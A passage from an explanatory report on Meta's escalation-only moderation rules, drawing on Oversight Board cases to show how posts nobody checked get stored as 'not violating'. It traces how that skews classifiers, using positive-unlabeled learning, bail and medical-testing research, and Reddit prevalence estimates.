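# What models learn from rules that are enforced only when a case is escalated

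## How rules enforced only on escalation work

Content moderation means deciding which posts on a platform break its rules and what to do about them. On the largest platforms, most of this is at-scale review, done by automated systems and by thousands of frontline reviewers who work through long queues with fixed instructions. A small share of cases is escalated, or passed up to specialist teams with more context and authority. Some written rules are escalation-only, meaning that only these teams may enforce them, so a frontline reviewer who sees a plain violation is not allowed to act on it.

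Platforms train their automated systems on the results of past reviews. If most violations of an escalation-only rule never reach a specialist, the data may show them as harmless or omit them entirely, and systems trained on it will have the same gap. Developers of AI assistants can run into a related problem when they train models on ratings from people who aren't specialists in the subject.

Much of the public evidence on how such rules work concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. It questions the company before ruling and can overturn its decision on a post. Meta must respond to the Board's wider recommendations but does not have to follow them. The Board's decisions include many details about internal procedure that Meta's policy pages leave out.

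### The Ronaldo video

In September 2024, a Facebook user posted a video in which Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer, seemed to urge people to download an app for Plinko, a game in which a ball drops down a pegged board. The imitated voice did not match his lip movements. It said average players could earn more from the game than a schoolteacher, bus driver or grocery worker earns, but the download link led to a different game. The post drew more than 600,000 views and more than 50 user reports. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (May 2025), Meta did not prioritize the post for human review when users reported it or when one of them appealed. Meta removed it only after the Board selected the case.

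The rule that Meta then applied prohibits pretending to be a famous person to scam or defraud. The published policy lists it separately, under a heading for rules that require "additional information and/or context to enforce." The Oversight Board explained that only specialized teams, not at-scale reviewers, may enforce the rules in that list, although a reader could easily take the heading for a remark about difficult cases.

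The immediate reason the Ronaldo video was not removed under this rule was that nobody looked at it. A frontline reviewer who had looked could not have used the rule anyway, although it fitted best. The reviewer might still have been able to remove the post under Meta's spam rule against misleading links, which it also broke, because nothing in the decision marks that rule as escalation-only. The case therefore illustrates the problem but is not a clean test of it.

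The same heading appears in several of Meta's policies, above rules that otherwise have little in common. In Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* it covers bribery, vaccine scams and the sale of hidden cameras as well as fake celebrities. In Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* many of the entries depend on whether the target, or someone authorized to speak for the target, confirms that the content is unwanted. A reviewer could not determine that from the post alone, even with more skill or time. When a video's sound and picture do not match, however, much of the evidence is on the screen.

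### How a case reaches a specialist

Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) describes a process in which posts that automated systems can't assess with confidence go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them on to experts in the company's operations and policy teams if needed. The Oversight Board found a gap in this process for escalation-only rules. In an earlier case, about Armenian prisoners of war, the Board had accepted that a rule against exposing prisoners' identities needed expert judgment. It later learned that frontline moderators have neither the instructions nor the power to identify content that breaks such a rule. A case therefore has to reach the specialists another way, and the Board's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (April 2024) gives the examples of a report from a Trusted Partner and significant press coverage.

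Trusted Partners are NGOs, humanitarian agencies and human rights researchers in 113 countries that report content to Meta through a dedicated channel. By either route, a post is more likely to be escalated if somebody well connected has already noticed it. A threat against a known activist in a capital city has a fair chance of reaching a partner organization, but the same threat against someone with no contacts at one probably does not. The violations that specialists see are therefore not a random sample of all violations, which matters for any later use of the data.

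### Veiled threats in Peru

In a case from Peru, a person did review the post. In July 2024, a member of La Resistencia, a group with a record of intimidating journalists and activists, posted an altered headshot of a well-known human rights defender with blood running down her face. The caption accused NGOs of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protest. A user reported the post three days later. A human reviewer found no violation, and Meta's system closed the appeal without further review.

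Meta has a rule for coded threats, in which the author does not spell out the method of violence. It has two parts, and a post must meet both:

- A threat signal, which comes from the post. The coded statement appears in a retaliatory context, for instance, or it works as a threatening call to action.
- A context signal, which comes mostly from outside the post. Local experts may confirm that the statement could lead to imminent violence, or the target may have reported it.

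Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), its reply to the Oversight Board, gives the example of a post saying that someone will pay for what they have done and that the writer knows where to find them. Specialists read the whole post and gather what Meta and its outside contacts know about the two people before they decide. A frontline reviewer checks for a target, a method and a few other clear signals. The post in the Peru case had no stated method. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (May 2025), the reviewer could neither use judgment on the veiled threat nor send the post to a team that could.

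A Trusted Partner eventually reported the post. Meta's escalation team reviewed the account behind it, found that the user ran several accounts under the same or a similar name, and disabled the account for that reason. Since this removed the post from view, the team did not assess it further. When the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the post again and stood by its original decision. It interpreted the picture as a claim that the woman had "blood on her hands", and noted that she looked calm and was smiling slightly. The Board unanimously found this interpretation wrong. She was smiling because someone had added blood to her ordinary professional portrait, in a pattern that suggested a head wound, and the picture did not show her hands.

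The specialist's answer can be wrong, then. But the opinion the Board overturned had not gone through Meta's full procedure. Meta said it had not consulted its wider group of internal and outside experts about the veiled-threat rule, because the account was already gone and the work would have been "resource-intensive". Since the full procedure takes so much work, many escalated cases presumably get something less.

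Escalating a case further does not always produce agreement. In September 2026, the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* again overturned Meta's reading, this time by a majority. The case concerned a deepfake of a Scottish councillor, another post whose reports had not received priority for human review. The majority thought the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence, while a minority thought it was aimed at the politician's supposed views. When rules depend this heavily on context, the correct label is sometimes disputed.

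Nobody outside Meta can say how common veiled threats are, and it is not clear that anyone inside can either. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not track how many pieces of content it reviews under the rule, so the Board could not estimate prevalence (the share of all posts that break the rule) or the number of missed cases. The Board asked Meta to assess accuracy every year, with attention to threats that wrongly stay up. Meta answered that accuracy is hard to assess when the outcome depends on regional and historical circumstances, and offered to evaluate samples of content that had already been escalated. That would help find specialists' mistakes but would miss threats that never reached a specialist, which were the Board's larger worry.

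### Two cases from armed conflicts

The Sudan decision concerned a video from August 2023 in which armed men of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that Meta had designated a terrorist organization, showed off a captive. Three users reported it four times. Meta's system gave the post low scores for severity and expected views, so it did not prioritize the reports, and low-ranked reports typically close after 48 hours. The video broke both the escalation-only rule against revealing the identity of prisoners of war and the rule against supporting designated organizations. Meta removed it in October under the second rule.

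The other case involves a warning label rather than removal. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source shared an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. It gathered over 700,000 views, and six users reported it a total of nine times. Meta has a "High Risk AI" label for such deceptive content, but only its in-house policy teams can attach it, and nobody escalated the post until the Oversight Board selected the case. By then, Meta said, too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (March 2026), the Board found that the post should have carried the label and called for clearer escalation channels from automated systems and at-scale review. Meta is assessing whether it can apply the label more often. The Board expresses some impatience with that answer in *Meta Should Move Faster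 and Bolder on AI Content* (2026), since a few earlier recommendations have stayed at that stage for more than two years.

### Why Meta keeps some rules for specialists

Meta argues that the restriction keeps enforcement consistent. In the Ronaldo case, it said that specialists must confirm that the celebrity did not endorse the product, and that frontline readings of "fake persona" "could vary across regions and introduce inconsistencies in enforcement". This argument is partly convincing, because a reviewer in one country may not recognize a celebrity from another, and real celebrities do advertise gambling apps. When thousands of people apply a rule from a short instruction, they will also act against some innocent posts. Those posts can be important when they show prisoners of war, because people share such footage to document abuses.

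The Oversight Board replied that even if some cases need expertise, others are obvious, including this one, and that Meta could give reviewers a list of indicators, such as watermarks, metadata, and a mismatch between sound and picture. It added that real endorsements are probably protected from wrongful removal in other ways, such as through contacts at Meta or the company's extra review for certain accounts. The Board thought Meta was likely leaving up significant amounts of scam content to spare a small number of genuine endorsements.

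The Board based that last claim on press reports and incident databases, and had no count. Its search of Meta's ad library found over 3,900 active ads for "Plinko app", about 3,500 of them with video, but the Board reported only that "several" of these used similar fake endorsements. A Meta spokesperson responded that "many of the Board's claims are simply inaccurate" and pointed to a test of facial recognition against celebrity scams, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake scams*.

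The disagreement depends on what share of violations a briefly trained reviewer could recognize, a figure neither side has published. If the share is large, reserving the rule for specialists means missing a great deal of content for little gain in accuracy, but Meta's caution looks better if it is small. *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, Meta's reply of August 2025, confirms that the company still enforced the rule on escalation while it worked on face-matching tools and assessed ways to enforce more broadly. A more recent copy of the fraud policy extends the rule to unauthorized use of a famous person's image and leaves it under the same heading.

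Meta sometimes has frontline reviewers enforce a rule that was previously enforced only on escalation. Meta's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) records that, after the Sudan decision, the company committed to giving these reviewers guidance for removing prisoner-of-war content in that country. This improves enforcement but makes the data harder to use, because the same kind of video could now get different labels in Sudan and elsewhere, or before and after the change, even though the written prohibition is the same throughout.

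### How a violation comes to be stored wrongly

A post's recorded label is how it is marked in the stored data, which may not match whether it broke the rule. Meta's databases are not public, so what they contain about the posts above can only be inferred. The cases show several ways the label could be wrong.

- Nobody reviews the post. The Ronaldo video stayed up this way, as did the Sudan video until the Board intervened. If engineers later treat posts that stayed up as examples of acceptable content, the violation becomes an unchecked negative: an item stored as "not violating" that nobody ever checked against the rule in question.
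- Someone reviews the post without authority to apply the rule. The Peruvian post went through this. It too is an unchecked negative as far as veiled threats are concerned, and a harder one to detect, because there is a real human decision behind it. The reviewer may have answered correctly every question the instructions asked.
- Meta removes the post under another rule. When content breaks several rules, the company enforces under the most severe, so the Sudan video became an example of support for a terrorist organization and perhaps never an example of exposing a prisoner. In Peru, Meta took down an account for duplication, which left no finding about the threat. The Haifa video disappeared because Meta disabled the accounts behind the page for misrepresentation and engagement abuse.
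- One copy goes and another stays. The user who posted the Ronaldo video had apparently paid to promote it, which creates an advertisement from the post. Meta disabled the advertisement for breaking its advertising rules and left the original post up, since a finding against an ad did not trigger any review of the post underneath. The Board also found other versions of the Haifa video on Meta's platforms weeks later, none of them labelled.

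Meta has technology that partly addresses the last problem. Its *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes software that acts on new content when it matches or nearly matches content already known to violate the rules. In Meta's example, a screenshot of a false health headline is the same false headline even if it includes a computer's menu bar. But a copy with two small wording changes may be true, so a matcher loose enough to catch the screenshot could also remove the reworded copy, while a stricter one would miss the screenshot. Matching also requires a known violation, which an escalation-only rule seldom provides.

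Specialists also make mistakes, as the Board found in Peru, and these lead to wrong labels. Such labels are probably far fewer than those from other sources, but engineers have less reason to question a label from the most senior reviewers.

### Classifiers and training labels

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. In moderation, it scores a post using measurable features such as its words and images. A score of 0.9, for example, might mean the post very likely breaks the fraud rules. In the setup Meta described in 2022, a model makes the prediction and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people, or send it to a human reviewer.

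Engineers build a classifier from examples. Each example is a post with a training label, which is the answer the classifier should give, such as "violating" or "not violating". Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores are close to the labels. This basic form of training doesn't use the written rule. If the Ronaldo video is labeled "not violating" in the training set, training lowers the score for that video and others like it, just as it would for footage of a birthday party. The classifier therefore learns to estimate the chance that reviewers record a post as a violation, which for an escalation-only rule may be far below the chance that the post is one.

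How far this happens at Meta depends on which labels the company uses, and it has published little about that. According to Meta's page on how it prioritizes content for review, updated in November 2024, severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation determine what people review first. The page says of each decision reviewers make that "we use that information to train our technology". Taken literally, this would include the decision that the Peruvian post was fine. A 2022 Meta page on training mentions a system that learns directly from millions of current posts and helps pick the training data, but it doesn't explain how the system picks the data.

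Meta has described its training data most fully for the video classifiers that detect dangerous organizations. In its reply on Sudan, Meta said that it chooses this data based on regional prevalence, how much content people can label, and how useful the data is to the classifier. It also said that regional teams set aside relevant content for later training, so at least some of the data is collected deliberately and doesn't just come from the review queue. Meta promised the Board an audit of the data but would share the results only in confidence. It said that prisoner-of-war content is "often too nuanced for classifier detection", and that its staff sometimes search for it by keyword instead.

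More recent changes could help. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual move to more advanced AI systems, which the company compares with its most experienced reviewers before letting them make enforcement decisions. Those reviewers' decisions are a better standard than the average frontline decision if the reviewers are allowed to apply the escalation-only rules, but Meta has not said whether they are. It reports encouraging early results, including an 80% fall in user reports of high-profile impersonation. Fewer reports may well mean fewer impersonators, but the figure doesn't count those that users didn't report.

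Meta has not disclosed several facts that would settle the matter: whether a post that nobody reviewed can enter a training set as "not violating", whether a frontline decision to leave a post up clears it of every rule or only of the rules the reviewer could apply, and whether a specialist's later finding replaces the earlier label. A careful design would store a separate label for each rule and mark the escalation-only ones "not assessed". This would remove most of the false negatives but leave a shortage of examples. In the Sudan case, the Oversight Board wrote that escalation-only policies most likely produce too few human decisions to train a classifier. But a platform that trains no classifier for the narrow rule may still train a broad one for fraud or violence, and the same posts can enter that training set with whatever label the frontline reviewer gave them.

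## What a classifier learns when most violations are recorded as harmless

Suppose 1,000 posts look alike to a classifier and 800 of them break an escalation-only rule. One violation in ten reaches a specialist, who records it correctly, so the training set holds 80 posts marked "violating" and 920 marked "not violating". Engineers usually train classifiers with a penalty called log loss, which grows as a score moves away from the label. For posts that look alike, the total penalty is smallest when the score equals the share marked "violating". Here that share is 0.08, while the chance that any one of these posts breaks the rule is 0.8.

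The same calculation works for any group of posts. Let x stand for the features of a post that the classifier can use. Let p(x) be the chance that a post with those features breaks the rule. The enforcement rate, e(x), is the chance that a violation with those features ends up in the records as a violation. A post can get the label "violating" because it breaks the rule and somebody records that, or because it is harmless and somebody makes a mistake. If f(x) is the chance of such a mistake about a harmless post, then

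P(recorded as a violation | x) = p(x) · e(x) + (1 − p(x)) · f(x)

When nobody ever records a harmless post as a violation, f(x) is zero and the second term disappears:

P(recorded as a violation | x) = p(x) · e(x)

The classifier learns this product, a forecast of enforcement that can be very good. About 8% of the posts that score 0.08 will appear in the records as violations, so an engineer who compares the scores with the records will find nothing wrong. The formula describes an ideal classifier with unlimited examples, and only experiments can show how closely real networks follow it.

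Setting f(x) to zero is a strong assumption when enforcement is rare, because even a small f can then account for much of the score. With e at 0.05 and f at 0.01, a post with p = 0.1 gets 0.005 of its score from real violations and 0.009 from harmless posts mistakenly recorded as violations. If f were larger than e, the posts most likely to break the rule would get the lowest scores. The problem is probably small for escalation-only rules, since few harmless posts reach a specialist.

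Computer scientists call this kind of problem positive-unlabeled learning. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), describes training data in which some positive examples (members of the class one is looking for) are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. Medical records, for example, list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed, but many people with diabetes have no diagnosis. The survey uses the term "negativity" for the assumption that every unlabeled item is negative. It calls this assumption naive and plainly false, but notes that people often make it because it lets them use standard methods unchanged. A platform that stores unchecked posts as "not violating" makes the same assumption, perhaps without anyone having decided to.

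### One enforcement rate for every violation

In the simplest case, e(x) is the same for every violation, as if the recorded violations were chosen at random. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that each score is then the true probability multiplied by that constant. Posts that are more likely to break the rule therefore still score higher, but no score can exceed the constant. If e is 0.10, a post with p = 0.8 scores 0.08, and a system that acts on scores above 0.5 never acts. Dividing every score by 0.10 restores the true probabilities. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 instead would produce the same decisions.

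The damage from the shrinkage depends on how the platform uses the scores. A team that reviews the 500 highest-scoring posts each day gets the same 500 posts with or without it, while automatic deletion above a fixed threshold stops. The shrinkage can also put posts in the wrong order when a platform combines scores from different classifiers into one review queue. Suppose the enforcement rate is 0.10 for celebrity scams and 0.90 for ordinary spam. A post with an 80% chance of being a scam scores 0.08, and a post with a 30% chance of being spam scores 0.27. The doubtful spam goes ahead of the likely scam, even though each classifier ranks its own posts correctly.

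Dividing by e requires an estimate of it. Elkan and Noto suggested setting aside some of the positively labeled examples and averaging the classifier's scores on them. They tried this on artificial data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, where only 20% of the positives had labels. The average over 20 labeled examples was 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2.

The proof behind this shortcut assumes that the features of a labeled example leave no doubt that it is positive, so that p(x) is 1 and the score equals e exactly. Content moderation often violates this assumption. In the opening example, p is 0.8 for every post in the group, so the recorded violations score 0.08 on average. Dividing by 0.08 instead of 0.10 turns an 80% chance into a certainty, because the shortcut counts real ambiguity as missing enforcement.

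Elkan and Noto also tested their approach on the practical task of finding proteins that belonged in a specialized database but were missing from it. They used 2,453 records from the database as positive examples and 4,906 records from a general protein collection as unlabeled ones. Earlier manual work had shown that 348 of the unlabeled records were really positive. A classifier trained on the true labels was 96.0% accurate, while two that used only the incomplete labels, with corrections based on the constant, reached 95.0% and 95.7%.

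This is encouraging, but about 88% of the positives in that experiment had labels. An escalation-only rule with an enforcement rate of 10% would leave about a ninth as many labeled positives from the same pool. In theory a classifier can still learn the correct order, but it may not learn it well from so few examples.

### Enforcement that favors some kinds of violation

A constant rate is hard to believe when cases reach specialists through Trusted Partners and press coverage. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) makes the same objection about medicine. A patient's record contains a diagnosis only if the patient went to a doctor, which depends on how bad the symptoms were and on the patient's social and economic position.

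When enforcement varies with the visible features of a post, a classifier's scores can also rank posts in the wrong order. For example, a classifier might be trained on 1,000 posts that look like celebrity scams and 1,000 that look like coded threats against little-known people. The numbers below are invented.

| | Possible celebrity scams | Possible coded threats |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 500 (p = 0.5) | 900 (p = 0.9) |
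| Violations in the records | 200 (e = 0.4) | 45 (e = 0.05) |
| Score the classifier learns | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Score divided by the overall enforcement rate, 0.175 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| Score divided by the group's own enforcement rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The threats are nearly twice as likely to break the rule, but they score less than a quarter as high. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the threats also flags all the possible scams, half of which are harmless. The correction for a constant rate doesn't work either. The records contain 245 of the 1,400 violations, and dividing the scores by this overall rate of 0.175 doesn't change their order and gives the scams a probability above 1. The engineer can tell from the impossible value that something is wrong, but with slightly different numbers there would be no warning.

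The classifier reverses the order of two groups when the group less likely to break the rule has the higher enforcement rate, and the ratio between the enforcement rates is larger than the ratio between the true probabilities. In the table, the enforcement rates differ by a factor of 8 and the probabilities by a factor of 1.8. If two groups both break the rule at least half the time, their probabilities differ by a factor of 2 at most, so a modest difference in enforcement is enough to reverse them.

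The classifier can still rank cases correctly if the violations that look most like violations are also the most likely to be caught, because e(x) then rises along with p(x) and their product keeps the right order. Bekker and Davis call this the probabilistic gap assumption in their survey and consider it natural in many applications. For instance, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose, and people are more likely to click on ads that interest them more. The assumption may also be reasonable for rules that frontline reviewers can apply, because they will usually catch the blatant cases first.

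For escalation-only rules, the assumption is doubtful. Even an obvious fake like the Ronaldo video did not reach a specialist by the usual routes, and posts often get there because of who the target is or because a journalist took an interest. A classifier trained on the results could learn to treat a well-known name as evidence of a violation and an obscure one as evidence that a post is harmless, since both patterns would match the records.

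### Violations that never enter the records

If nobody ever records a certain kind of violation, e(x) is zero, so the product is zero whatever the value of p(x). A kind of post that breaks the rule 90% of the time gets the same score as one that breaks it 1% of the time if neither is ever recorded, and we can no longer divide by e(x) to recover p(x).

Medical researchers have found the same limit. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) developed a method for training on incomplete test results, and they note that it can't learn anything about patients who have no chance of being tested. In the earlier *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) gave every simulated patient at least a small chance of a test, because otherwise the classifier might have nothing to learn from.

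In practice, a very low rate is hard to distinguish from zero. If specialists record one violation in a thousand and the training data contain 500 violations of a given kind, there is a 61% chance that none of them was recorded.

A platform can leave unchecked posts out of the training data or include them as "not violating". If it leaves them out, the classifier has to extrapolate from the examples it has. That may work reasonably well, since a threat against a village shopkeeper can use much the same words as a threat against a famous journalist. If the platform includes them as "not violating", training pushes their scores down and counteracts this extrapolation. The classifier then confidently scores the threat against the shopkeeper as harmless, even though the specialists have done the same amount of work as in the first case.

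### Context that the classifier does not have

Specialists often base their decisions on facts that are not in the post. Suppose 1,000 posts use almost the same words as Meta's example of a veiled threat. In 300 of them, the writer has a history of harassing the target, and a specialist would find a violation. The other 700 are jokes or quarrels between friends.

These 1,000 posts are identical inputs to a classifier that receives only the text, but their correct answers differ. Training teaches it to predict the average label, so all 1,000 would score 0.3 even if specialists reviewed every post and made no mistakes. To do better, the classifier would need more information, such as the history between the two accounts or a report from the target.

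Incomplete enforcement makes this worse. Suppose partner organizations pass 60 of the 300 real threats to specialists, along with 10 of the harmless posts, and the specialists judge all 70 correctly. If the platform stores everything else as "not violating", the classifier learns a score of 60 out of 1,000, or 0.06. An engineer who knows that nobody checked the other posts might train only on the 70 reviewed ones, but that classifier learns 60 out of 70, or 0.86. Both scores are far from the true figure of 0.30.

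The second error arises because the people who escalate posts also have context. A partner organization reports a post because it knows the writer is dangerous, so the posts it reports are more likely to be violations than other posts with the same words. The formula still holds with p = 0.3 and e = 0.2, but e depends on things that are not in the data, so engineers can't model it from the features of the post alone.

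### Why the records do not reveal the enforcement rate

Every correction so far has used a known value of e(x), but the records contain only the share of each kind of post that reviewers recorded as violations. In the earlier table, this share was 0.045 for the coded threats, because p was 0.9 and e was 0.05. It would also be 0.045 if p were 0.05 and e were 0.9, meaning that the posts were nearly always harmless and the platform caught nearly all the violations. The two situations can't be distinguished from the records, even though they call for opposite responses.

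*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) points out that a model can set e to 1 everywhere and treat the recorded share as the true probability. This explains the data perfectly, so an algorithm that searches for the best fit cannot rule it out. More data of the same kind would not help, because even ten million posts would only make the estimate of 0.045 more precise.

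Since e can't be more than 1, and assuming again that nobody records harmless posts as violations, p, the true share of violations among the possible threats, is between 4.5% and 100%. A count of recorded veiled threats would likewise not have given the Oversight Board the prevalence figure it wanted from Meta, because a low count could mean few threats or little enforcement.

To get any further, one has to assume something about p or e. Some of the assumptions that researchers have proposed are:

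- **Enforcement depends on only a few features.** Bekker and colleagues consider data in which the labeling decision uses fewer features than the classifier does. If escalation depended only on a post's language and country, for example, the rate would be constant within each combination of the two, and the method for constant rates could be applied to each combination separately. That method still needs its own assumption, such as a set of posts in each group that are certain violations.
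- **Both probabilities follow a particular curve.** Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that p and e can be recovered if both are logistic functions, which are S-shaped curves, with different parameters. Since multiplication gives the same result in either order, one still needs some outside knowledge to tell which curve describes violations and which describes enforcement.

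*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* proposes another weaker assumption, on the grounds that existing methods either must estimate the chance of a label for each example or restrict the labeling process too much. What Meta escalates depends on a mixture of press coverage, partner reports and staff time. An assumption about the shape of a curve may be sensible for some datasets, but it is difficult to see why that mixture should satisfy one.

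Information from outside the records is more convincing. A hospital might have a written protocol for who gets a test, and then the enforcement rate is known in advance. Labeling a small random sample of all items, as Bekker and Davis suggest, gives a direct estimate of how common positives are. For an escalation-only rule, this would mean a random audit by people who are allowed to apply the rule.

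### Missing labels in bail decisions

The best-known research on labels that depend on earlier decisions concerns bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court can find out whether the defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes such data as selectively labeled and proposes a method called contraction for comparing algorithms with judges despite the missing outcomes. The paper tests the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

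Contraction relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Cases go to judges more or less by chance, depending on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The method starts with the people the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. The algorithm then picks additional people from this group to jail, highest predicted risk first, until the total matches the number a stricter judge would have jailed. Its results can be compared with that judge's without guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

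*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones raised the jailing rate by 13.0 percentage points and cut missed court appearances by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

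The paper's most widely quoted estimate is less certain. It is that the algorithm could cut missed appearances by about a quarter without jailing more people. The algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants who were released. Training only on the reviewed threats has the same weakness. If judges noticed something about the jailed defendants that is not in the data, these estimates are too optimistic. The researchers found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden factors.

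The study also tested whether unrecorded factors, such as a defendant's appearance, helped judges make better decisions. It trained a model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone, then used those predictions to set the order in which defendants would be released. The model did better than the judges, so the unrecorded factors seem to have made their decisions worse on average.

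Under Meta's veiled-threat rule, the extra context that specialists have is part of the definition of a violation, so a decision made without it is about a different question. A judge's impression of a defendant, by contrast, is a clue to a later event that the court can observe. Even if such impressions are mostly noise, it doesn't follow that specialists' context is too.

Bail data have an advantage over most moderation data because they visibly leave the outcome blank when a defendant is jailed. If a court instead recorded those defendants as "returned for the hearing", an algorithm trained on the records would learn that many of the riskiest defendants were perfectly reliable, since judges tend to jail the people they consider most likely to flee. A platform makes the same mistake when it stores unreviewed posts as "not violating".

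Contraction would also be hard to copy, because a platform would need several teams that are randomly assigned similar posts and escalate them at different rates. The team that escalates the most would then reveal what the others miss. But where frontline reviewers can't escalate a post at all, as in the Peru case, no team is equivalent to a lenient judge.

Evaluation is still an active research problem even when it is clear which labels are missing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses new statistical methods for it and attributes the difficulty to data collected under the same decision system that one hopes to improve.

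### Untested patients counted as healthy

The closest studied parallel to unchecked negatives comes from medicine. Researchers who build models to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often use definitions that involve a laboratory test, so a patient who never had the test counts as not having had sepsis. Chang and Wiens write the recorded label as the true condition multiplied by the test decision, where each is either 1 or 0. An untested patient always gets a 0, just as an unescalated post does. Averaged over patients with the same features, the recorded label is again p(x) · e(x), provided that the test is accurate and the decision to test does not depend on anything outside those features that is related to the illness.

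Chang and colleagues use the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates between groups of patients. "Censorship" here refers to hidden test results, not the removal of speech. They studied three situations to learn when these differences make a model less accurate for one group than for another.

In the first, the two groups have the same mix of features, and the same features mean the same risk. The model is then equally accurate for both groups even if doctors test one much less, because it cannot tell them apart. Its scores may still be too low for everyone. Similarly, if a moderation classifier could not distinguish threats against famous people from threats against unknown people, violations recorded in the famous cases would also raise the scores of the others. But names, languages and places usually make the two distinguishable.

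In the second situation, one group is at higher risk. Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten features each, who had the disease if a score based on those features reached 5. Simulated doctors tested everyone above a cutoff score, and Chang and colleagues gradually raised the cutoff from 5 to 7 for one group at a time. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one.

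Raising the cutoff for the high-risk group widened the gap in accuracy between the groups. When the cutoff was raised for the low-risk group, the gap within groups never exceeded 0.01, even when doctors missed nearly all of that group's sick patients. Most of the sick people were in the high-risk group, and the model could still learn from them. If this carries over to moderation, underenforcement harms a classifier most when it affects the people who receive the most abuse.

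In the third situation, the same features mean different things in different groups. Heart attacks, for example, can cause different symptoms in women and men. In the simulation, the accuracy gap widened as the groups became less alike and as doctors tested fewer patients in one of them. The same could well happen with veiled threats across languages and regions, because a phrase that is harmless in one country may be a known threat in another. A classifier would then learn the local meaning mainly in places where people escalate cases.

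The researchers then looked for differences in testing in MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records from Boston, comparing 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 admissions of Black patients. Black patients were significantly less likely to receive several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove doctors treated equally sick patients differently, since the two groups may have had different needs. The evidence that such gaps harm a model comes from the simulations, which assume that doctors follow a sharp cutoff and that a test amounts to a diagnosis.

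The comparison was possible because hospitals record which tests each patient had. A researcher can see that a patient had a blood count but no blood culture, and doubt the sepsis label. A stored moderation decision may not show which violations the reviewer checked for. The frontline decision in the Peru case is like a hospital testing a patient for anemia and then entering "healthy" in the file, without recording that nobody tested for sepsis.

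## What moderation records show about missed violations

Moderation records can't show how many violations a platform misses, but researchers can estimate the number by having people judge comments that moderators left up. They have done this for Reddit and Wikipedia, and on a smaller scale for newspapers, whose records are easier to obtain than Meta's. Nobody appears to have published a study of a classifier trained on a platform's escalation records.

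The available records are only analogues for escalation-only enforcement. They come from Reddit and Wikipedia, which volunteers moderate, and from newspapers, which rely on small newsroom teams. These moderators may act on any violation they see, so when one stays up, usually nobody read it, or the person who read it misjudged or tolerated it. The figures below show how limited attention and judgment lower the enforcement rate, e(x), but they don't measure the effect of limited authority, which an escalation-only rule adds.

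### Violations left up on Reddit

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, called subreddits, which write many of their own rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) studied 97 of the largest. It looked for violations of eight norms that most large subreddits share, including bans on personal attacks, bigotry and links to pornography. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues had earlier derived these norms from comments that moderators removed.

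Most comments are harmless, so reading a purely random sample would have taken a great deal of work for each violation found. Park and colleagues used two stages instead:

1. They trained one classifier per subreddit on equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments, to predict whether that subreddit's moderators would remove a comment. They then ran all 97 classifiers on 485,000 comments that were still up, and flagged a comment if at least 80 classifiers predicted removal.
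2. Workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read a random selection of the flagged comments after passing a test. Three people judged each comment and the majority decided.

Only about one flagged comment in five was a real violation. In a hand check by the lead author, the share was still 28% among comments that 90 or more classifiers flagged. One reason is that half of the training examples were removed comments, whereas moderators removed only about 1% of comments, so the classifiers predicted removal far too often. Another is that moderators remove comments for many reasons besides the eight norms, and a classifier trained on removals learns all of those reasons at once. The paper's totals imply that only about 800,000 of some 2.8 million removed comments broke any of the eight norms.

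Park and colleagues estimated that at least one norm was broken by 6.25% of the comments left up in 2016–2017 (95% confidence interval 5.36% to 7.13%) and 4.28% of those left up during three weeks in December 2020 (2.50% to 6.26%). The abstract gives these figures as shares of all comments, and the introduction gives 6.39% and 4.44%, but these discrepancies are small compared with the uncertainty.

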